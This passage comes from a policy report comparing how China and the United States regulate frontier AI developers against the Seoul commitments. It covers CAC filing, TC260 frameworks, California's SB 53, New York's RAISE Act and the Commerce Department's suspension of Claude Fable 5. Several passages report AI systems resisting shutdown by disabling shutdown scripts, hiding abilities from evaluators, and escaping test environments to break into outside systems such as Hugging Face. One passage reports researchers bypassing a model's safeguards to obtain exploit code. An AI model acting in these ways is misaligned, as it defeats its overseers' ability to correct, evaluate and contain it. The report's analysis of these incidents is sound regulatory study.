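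| Generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Use lawful training data; control output; assess security and file before launch |
| Labelling of AI content | In force 1 September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden identifier in the file's metadata |
| Ethics review | Issued 2 April 2026 | Set up an ethics committee; send some high-risk projects to outside experts |
| AI companions | In force 15 July 2026 | Disclose that the companion is an AI; offer minors no virtual partners |

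The duty to file and assess security applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, officials have read that phrase so broadly in an older assessment scheme that it covers virtually every product through which users exchange information. The wording reflects the regulators' first concern. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

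The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese rule on "AI safety" may be largely about censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that some of what the state counts as safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A foreign laboratory that hears that a Chinese model has passed its safety assessment should therefore ask what the assessment covered.

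The generative AI measures also exempt research and development that the public cannot use, so a Chinese company can train a dangerous model and run it internally without filing anything under those measures. Commitment IV of the Seoul pledge is broader in this respect because it also covers development.

### One chatbot, from testing to launch

A Beijing company that has trained its own model needs a security assessment before it can offer the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot. The company can conduct the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, and it submits the report with its filing. This procedure comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, written by TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, and translated by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

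The current test follows GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from April 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the standard's 31 categories of risk, which concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which is not legally binding. In practice, though, regulators use such standards to judge whether a company has met its legal duties, so ignoring this one would put a company's filing at considerable risk.

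According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial compliance site, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The last set catches chatbots that pass the refusal test by declining anything that sounds sensitive. The file also includes a list of filtered keywords and the rules staff followed to label the training data.

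The provincial office of the CAC reviews the file, and then the national CAC reviews it. According to the same site, the process takes three to six months. The company has to finish it before launch, so officials at either level can keep the chatbot off the market by declining to accept the file. A second company that builds an app on the approved model through its programming interface only has to register with the provincial office, which takes two to three months.

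Once the chatbot is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number, label what the chatbot generates, and handle complaints. The CAC can review the service again at any time. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against services that had skipped filing, reviewed content poorly or failed to label it, and in June it opened a platform where the public can report violations.

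By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Fourteen months later the total was 796, and another 481 apps had been registered locally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. These figures cover only successes, so they don't show how many applicants the CAC rejected or how many changed their models to pass.

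This procedure does not require the company to measure how much its model would help a novice make a virus, or whether the model would resist being shut down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They add that the standard's numerical pass marks show regulators are willing to set measurable requirements, and that the CAC could extend the same procedure to catastrophic risks. The CAC already has a point at which it can stop a release, which many governments lack.

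### Ethics review reaches into research

The ethics-review measures come closer than the older rules to what the Seoul signatories promised, because they apply before a product exists. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued them on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before work proceeds. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, points out in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that an earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit" and that the final version dropped that phrase.

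Three kinds of project also need review by outside experts: systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at stake. A large chatbot might well fall into the second category, and an agent that controls industrial equipment might fall into the third. A model that is unusually good at biology doesn't clearly fit any of the three, unless its developer builds it into such a system.

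The committees are supposed to check, among other things, whether a model is controllable and can withstand attacks. But the measures don't require a company to set a threshold beyond which it would abandon a model, or to publish its reasoning. Much depends on standards for risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills, which two state-linked institutes are still preparing. MIIT is piloting the system in ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

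### Three versions of the TC260 framework

The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework contains China's fullest official account of severe AI risks. TC260 publishes it every September under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a toolbox and argues that the CAC, which had not rushed to issue new binding law after its generative AI rules, uses the framework to keep its influence.

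Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024, less than four months after the Seoul summit. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and indirect effects on society. It already noted that AI could help malicious people learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

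Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 15 September 2025, made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. It proposed that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, keep humans in charge of final decisions, and build in circuit breakers for extreme situations. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

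These levels differ from the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. The framework grades a system by its use, its intelligence and the scale of its deployment, and regulators in each sector are expected to adapt the scheme. A Chinese signatory could apply the official grades throughout its business without specifying what would make it stop developing or deploying a model.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes, companies and a technical centre of the CAC helped to write it. Its tone is more urgent. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI already shows signs of self-accelerating, recursive improvement, and raises the possibility that its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. It calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks.

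The third version of the framework cites incidents from industry reports, whereas the first had only speculated. It describes models that refused to stop when told to and disabled the script that would have shut them down. Other models hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. A new appendix covers how to manage the risks of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The framework also includes the risk that an agent might launch a cyberattack on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate goal.

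Yet the same document calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among supply chain safety risks. Because it serves several purposes, its passages on catastrophe are not a reliable forecast of the next regulation. In a report covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

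Other advisory texts cover AI incidents and agents. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and set out how providers should prepare for them. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the national planning agency issued joint opinions on agents. Under these opinions, developers should be able to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times describes these provisions as requirements, but Legal 500 classes the opinions as a policy document and says China still has no dedicated rules for agents.

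MIIT's research academy, CAICT, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the risks in the benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### Open weights

China's government has generally supported the release of open weights. Chinese developers justify it partly on security grounds, arguing that defenders can inspect, modify and run open models themselves. The Straits Times gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into the model platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to investigate after finding that tighter restrictions made US models less helpful.

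Official guidance has become more wary of releasing open weights but does not oppose it. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warns that criminals could more easily train malicious models and that a flaw in one base model could spread to everything built on it. Its remedy is a call for better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Version 3.0 adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because the developer alone writes the safety rules and outsiders can hardly audit them.

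Both criticisms are fair, but they need different responses. A regulator can order a closed developer to admit auditors after a model is released, but any check on open weights has to happen before release.

China's filing system makes no such check on the weights. It governs services offered to the Chinese public, so a company that adapts an open model for its own chatbot in China has to file, while someone who downloads the same weights abroad does not. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models, with tighter controls on distributing the most capable ones. They did not think regulation was urgent yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. The government has not taken up the idea. Concordia AI said the government's export-control proposal of October 2026 was "not the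 end of open weight".

### No duty to publish a safety framework

As of early December 2026, no Chinese rule requires a frontier developer to test its models specifically for severe risks such as biological misuse or loss of control, or to publish a safety framework. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues urged regulators to introduce both requirements. They argue that a framework like those promised at Seoul would fit into prevention and early warning, the first two stages of China's existing emergency system. The government had included AI security in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

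A general AI law could create these duties. The State Council, China's cabinet, wrote in its legislative plan of May 2026 that it would accelerate comprehensive legislation on AI. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, repeated the promise and added that safety standards and ethical norms should cover the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). If lawmakers took "whole life cycle" literally, the standards would apply to training as well as release. The government has not published a draft or given a date.

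Legal scholars have published several drafts, none of which has any official force. They differ a good deal on severe risk:

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. An outline of its next version asks developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks that could lead to catastrophe.
- Scholars around the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft in 2024 with extra oversight of advanced systems. They have since called for technical safety standards for frontier AI and for accountability when extreme risks materialise.
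- Nanjing University's draft of April 2026 is only 13 pages long. It bans some uses and lists high-risk ones, including systems whose capabilities may cause systemic risk, but leaves the details to later regulations.

Zhejiang University followed with a draft in October 2026. A law on the Academy's model could make something like the Seoul commitments compulsory for every large Chinese developer, including non-signatories such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A law on the Nanjing model would leave developers waiting for a second round of rules. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified law, and that such a law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

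### From industry pledges to regulation

Chinese authorities have sometimes let companies make pledges about a technology before regulating it. Singer gives recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as examples. Such a pledge shows regulators which duties companies accept as workable, and it gives companies time to build the necessary teams before anyone can be fined.

Regulation of agents may be following the same path. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by China's AI Industry Alliance. In April, TC260 published a 90-page report that proposed eight new standards, and the joint opinions came in May. But officials may have moved quickly because of OpenClaw, an autonomous agent program that spread rapidly through China that spring and drew warnings from several agencies. The order of events alone does not show that the pledge shaped the later documents.

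China has made less progress on severe risks. In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Chinese industry commitments, which include safety assessments before release. Two years later, the government has not turned them into a requirement to test for catastrophic risks. There is also no evidence that officials have used Zhipu's Seoul signature as a model. If the Seoul promises enter Chinese law, they will more likely do so through a domestic pledge or a TC260 standard than directly from the summit.

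### Fast compliance or minimum compliance

Observers draw opposite lessons from this system. Some see the state's authority over companies as an advantage for safety. Sheehan and Singer compare the TC260 framework with the voluntary risk guidance of the US standards agency, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. In their best example, TC260 mapped out the standards it wanted in January 2025, and the labelling rules were in force by September. The regulation on AI companions took effect about seven months after the draft. If Beijing decided that every frontier model needed a test for biological misuse, it could add one to the filing procedure, and companies would have to pass it to launch in China.

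The other view is that companies used to satisfying a regulator do what it checks and little more. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes Chinese laboratories as treating safety as a compliance obligation and regulators as concentrating on content rather than loss of control. On this view, a Chinese developer that passes the 31-category test has little reason to pay for further tests that regulators don't require.

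Regulators also have less absolute power than the first view suggests, because they listen to industry. The draft rules on AI companions required a human to take over in emergencies, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final rules require only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. Regulators might soften a demanding test for frontier models in the same way, particularly if companies said it would put them behind US competitors.

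The two views are more compatible than they first appear. If developers do only what the state demands, the gap in those demands on severe risks is serious. But some recent behaviour doesn't look like minimum compliance. Concordia AI's briefs for October 2026 covered a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. DeepSeek published its policy on severe risks in December 2026, although no law required it to. It may have thought the policy worthwhile, and it may also have expected a law and wanted its own version ready before regulators wrote theirs.

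## How the United States regulates AI developers, and how the two systems compare

Like China, the United States has no general AI law. Federal agencies test frontier models if the developers agree, California and New York have passed laws on severe AI risks, and courts can hold companies liable for harm. The federal government can also control exports for national-security reasons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power against Anthropic, which responded by switching off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

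### The 2023 order and its repeal

When nine US companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, federal policy already included similar requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-team tests. The order did not let the department block a release.

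An executive order directs federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to an article on Mondaq. The US signatories had promised at Seoul to involve their home government where appropriate, but the cancellation ended that government's power to demand their test results.

The Trump administration kept the AI testing body that the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department, but in 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot require a company to submit a model for testing or to withhold one from release.

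### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed the bill's successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Lawmakers had softened SB 53 before he signed it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, among other changes listed in an analysis for the California Legislature.

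Unlike the Seoul commitments, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does define a "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
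- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could find in much the same form without using an AI model.

The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". Most of these duties have a counterpart in the Seoul commitments.

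| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53, for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Write, publish, implement and comply with one |
| Thresholds | Set them and give examples of intolerable risk | Describe how the company defines and assesses them |
| A model over the threshold | Do not develop or deploy it if mitigations cannot reduce the risk enough | No general rule; follow the company's own framework |
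| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days |
| Results of risk assessments | Report publicly, with exceptions | Publish summaries by the time each new frontier model is released, with redactions where necessary |
| Models used inside the company | Covered, since the pledge applies to development | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months |
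| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The duty to comply is the most important addition. SB 53 does not set a company's thresholds, and it has no counterpart to commitment IV's promise to abandon an unsafe model. But a company that writes such a promise into its framework violates state law if it breaks the promise.

The invented Californian company set its threshold at control of five simulated networks, and its new model took over eight. Releasing that model anyway would have damaged only the company's reputation under the Seoul commitments, but the state could fine it under SB 53. Like the Seoul preamble, SB 53 does seem to let the company get around its threshold by raising it and publishing the reasons, although the attorney general might object. A company that fears this liability may also write a vaguer framework.

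The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for a large frontier developer, which takes in more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. In the game with two developers, a penalty changed behaviour only if it was larger than what a developer gained by rushing. A delay of a few weeks could easily cost one of these companies more than a fine, so the fine might not deter rushing unless the state counted many violations or the bad publicity did more harm than the fine itself.

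SB 53 may be more useful for exposing problems. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for honest and reasonable mistakes. If it removes secrets from a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

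The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections partly make up for the lack of inspectors, because the employees who run the tests are best placed to notice when a threshold has been breached.

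### Could SB 53 cover a Chinese developer?

On paper, the law could apply to a Chinese company, because its definitions do not mention headquarters, nationality or ownership. It covers any "person", including a company, that has trained or started training a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

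Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would easily pass the revenue test, because the whole group's revenue counts. Smaller specialists such as Zhipu might not, because an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the company. A developer that passes only the computing test has lighter duties. It must report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements, and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, but it doesn't have to summarise any risk assessments.

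The computing test is harder to apply from outside because outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power a company used. A developer that trains efficiently could also build a very capable model and stay below the threshold. The legislature seems to have expected such difficulties. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering among other things whether anyone other than the developer can verify whether a developer meets them.

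Enforcement abroad would be harder still. The attorney general would need to persuade a court that the court had authority over a company in Beijing, and then collect the fine. This would be more realistic against a company with offices or paying customers in California than against one that only posts model weights online.

Posting a model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, which covers making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. An open release therefore brings the same duties as a closed one. But if a Californian start-up adapts a Chinese model with little computing power and sells it, the start-up would probably not be a frontier developer, because its own computing use would fall below the threshold in the definition. If California also cannot apply the law to the original developer, nobody has to publish a risk assessment for that model.

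### The complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the relevant rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". In his view, the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their own choice and be honest about following it.

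The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No finding or penalty has been reported since, so it is unclear whether the office investigated, dropped the matter or is still considering it. The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty in court.

The complaint still shows the difference a law makes. Under the Seoul commitments alone, the group could only have published its criticism, but SB 53 let it complain to an official with the power to act. The group could not make a similar complaint about Zhipu in China, where no rule requires a safety framework.

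### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of law from California's but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she complained the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

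New York's amendments copy the definition of catastrophic risk and the framework requirements from California's SB 53, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Large developers will have to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Because the two states have similar requirements, a company should be able to write one framework for both.

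New York differs mainly in having its Department of Financial Services enforce the law. The department can also write further rules, so it may be able to make the framework requirements more demanding by itself, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to do so.

The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Read broadly, that could include a Chinese model that someone other than its developer runs on a server in Manhattan. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies that do business in New York and develop foundation models to check whether they qualify. A Chinese developer selling access to New York customers would be wise to check too.

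### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

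The order cannot repeal state laws. Only Congress can override them with a federal law, and only courts can strike them down. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI, a Seoul signatory, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026, members of Congress from both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. No further step in Congress has been reported. As far as is known, SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026 and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January.

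If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its duties, US companies' safety frameworks would become voluntary again. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law takes precedence. It also lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, so that companies would not have to follow two sets.

### Liability after harm

A company can also face claims under laws not written for AI. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune (2026), the state accuses them of knowingly releasing and aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The complaint, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office, relies on the state's consumer-protection law and on common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions.

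Suits of this kind could make a voluntary pledge matter in court, even in a state without a frontier AI law, because a company that advertises its safety thresholds and ignores them might be accused of deceiving customers. The Florida case is about ChatGPT's risks to its users, especially children, so it may not settle whether this argument works for catastrophic risks.

Attorneys general also intervene without suing. In August 2026, several of them wrote to OpenAI about the agent that escaped from a test and reached the internet before the break-in at Hugging Face. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), says OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated.

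SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report that escape. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or leads to catastrophic harm. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

### The June 2026 order on evaluation

The federal government resumed testing frontier models because it feared their use in cyberattacks. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries that the order would hurt US competitiveness, then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

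The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that these assessments may build on CAISI's existing work.

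The government sets this threshold, unlike those in the Seoul commitments. It determines which models officials would like to test, but not what happens if a model does badly. The White House stressed that the order creates no mandatory licence or pre-clearance, according to The American Bazaar. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, agreed that the order was "voluntary in form" but pointed to the institutions it builds, including the NSA's classified tests and a government-managed review period.

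Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. They would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

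Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments, and nobody outside the process can tell. If it does, a US signatory of the Seoul commitments could no longer offer an unreleased model to British testers, and Chinese developers would have even less chance of learning what such tests found. Six US companies made further voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September.

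### How the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the supposedly voluntary order, the government stopped a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

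Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company reportedly raised the concern with senior officials.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

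Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It argued that a narrow way round the safeguards did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and fair process set out in law.

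The two sides resolved the matter in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed off. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models could be diverted to the wrong users. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

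By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards. Unlike the voluntary pledge Anthropic had signed at Seoul, these promises carried a penalty, since Lutnick could restore the restrictions if the company broke them, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

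OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. At the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the public launch. Altman said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

It is doubtful that the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reproduce the code in Amazon's report, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the letter did not affect. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence. If Anthropic is right, attackers could have got the same help from a Chinese developer throughout the 19 days.

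### A disputed legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

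The letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on another that applies when goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

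It is also unclear whether someone who chats with a model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export stretches the term considerably, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The department's guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014 says that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department the power to regulate such access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

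The government could argue that access to a model may let a rival obtain some of the technology through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. People can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

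No court has ruled on any of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore issue such an order again, and a developer that thought it unlawful would still have to obey it before suing.

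Some people suspected that politics played a part. In February 2026 the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the concern went beyond one company, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

### The two systems side by side

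| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of control | Mainly before public launch, with further checks afterwards | State reports due by the day of release; optional federal tests beforehand; export orders can follow at any time |
| Risks targeted | Binding rules focus on content, data, discrimination and reliability; severe risks appear mostly in guidance | State laws target catastrophes; federal tests focus on cyberattacks |
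| Binding force | Filing is compulsory; advice on severe risks is not | State duties and export orders are compulsory; federal testing is not |
| Who decides | The CAC and its provincial offices | Companies choose their thresholds; state officials enforce them; the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access |
| Public disclosure | Lists of approved services, and published guidance; no duty to publish a safety framework | Frameworks and risk summaries under state law; the federal testing framework is secret |
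| Open weights | A public service built on them has to file; the weights alone do not | SB 53 treats their release like any other; no federal rule requires a test first |

The common description of China as strict and the United States as permissive is accurate for an ordinary chatbot. A Chinese company has to wait for the CAC to accept its filing, while a US competitor can launch the day it publishes its report, without seeking approval.

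For catastrophic risks, the contrast is roughly reversed. In China, a model that could help a novice make a virus can pass the 31-category test without its developer measuring that danger. In California, a large developer of such a model has to publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, summarise the results when it releases the model, and follow whatever limits it has set for itself. It could still set weak limits and release the model. But OpenAI can break state law by ignoring its own framework, whereas Zhipu would only be breaking a promise, unless SB 53 also applies to it.

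The two governments are more alike in how much discretion officials have. When the CAC rejects a filing, outsiders rarely learn why. The Commerce Department shut off a leading US model with a private letter. The Chinese system is more predictable in one respect, because companies know before launch which tests regulators expect, while US developers had no warning that they might need a licence to let foreigners chat with their models.

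Even so, the Fable 5 letter is a poor substitute for a safety rule. It did not bar Americans from using the model, so a company that could check nationality could have kept serving them, however dangerous the model was. The letter also worked only because Anthropic had not released the weights.

A Chinese developer would also have learned little from the episode about whether its US rivals keep their safety promises. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because the US government told it to deny foreigners access, a decision Anthropic thought was wrong, and not because the model had crossed a threshold in the company's own framework.

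## Audits of whether signatories published and kept safety frameworks

No official body checks whether companies keep their Seoul promises, so outsiders have tried to check by reading the companies' documents. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This promise is the easiest to check because it had a deadline.

### Who published a framework

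By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents. None of the 12 was a Chinese company.

| Headquarters | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | none | MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI |
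| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | none | Mistral AI |

IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR included neither in its 12.

The Chinese signatories did worst as a group, but three companies are a small sample, and five of the eight missing companies are based outside China. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the deadline. This only partly excuses them, because Magic and Nvidia joined on the same day and both appear on METR's list.

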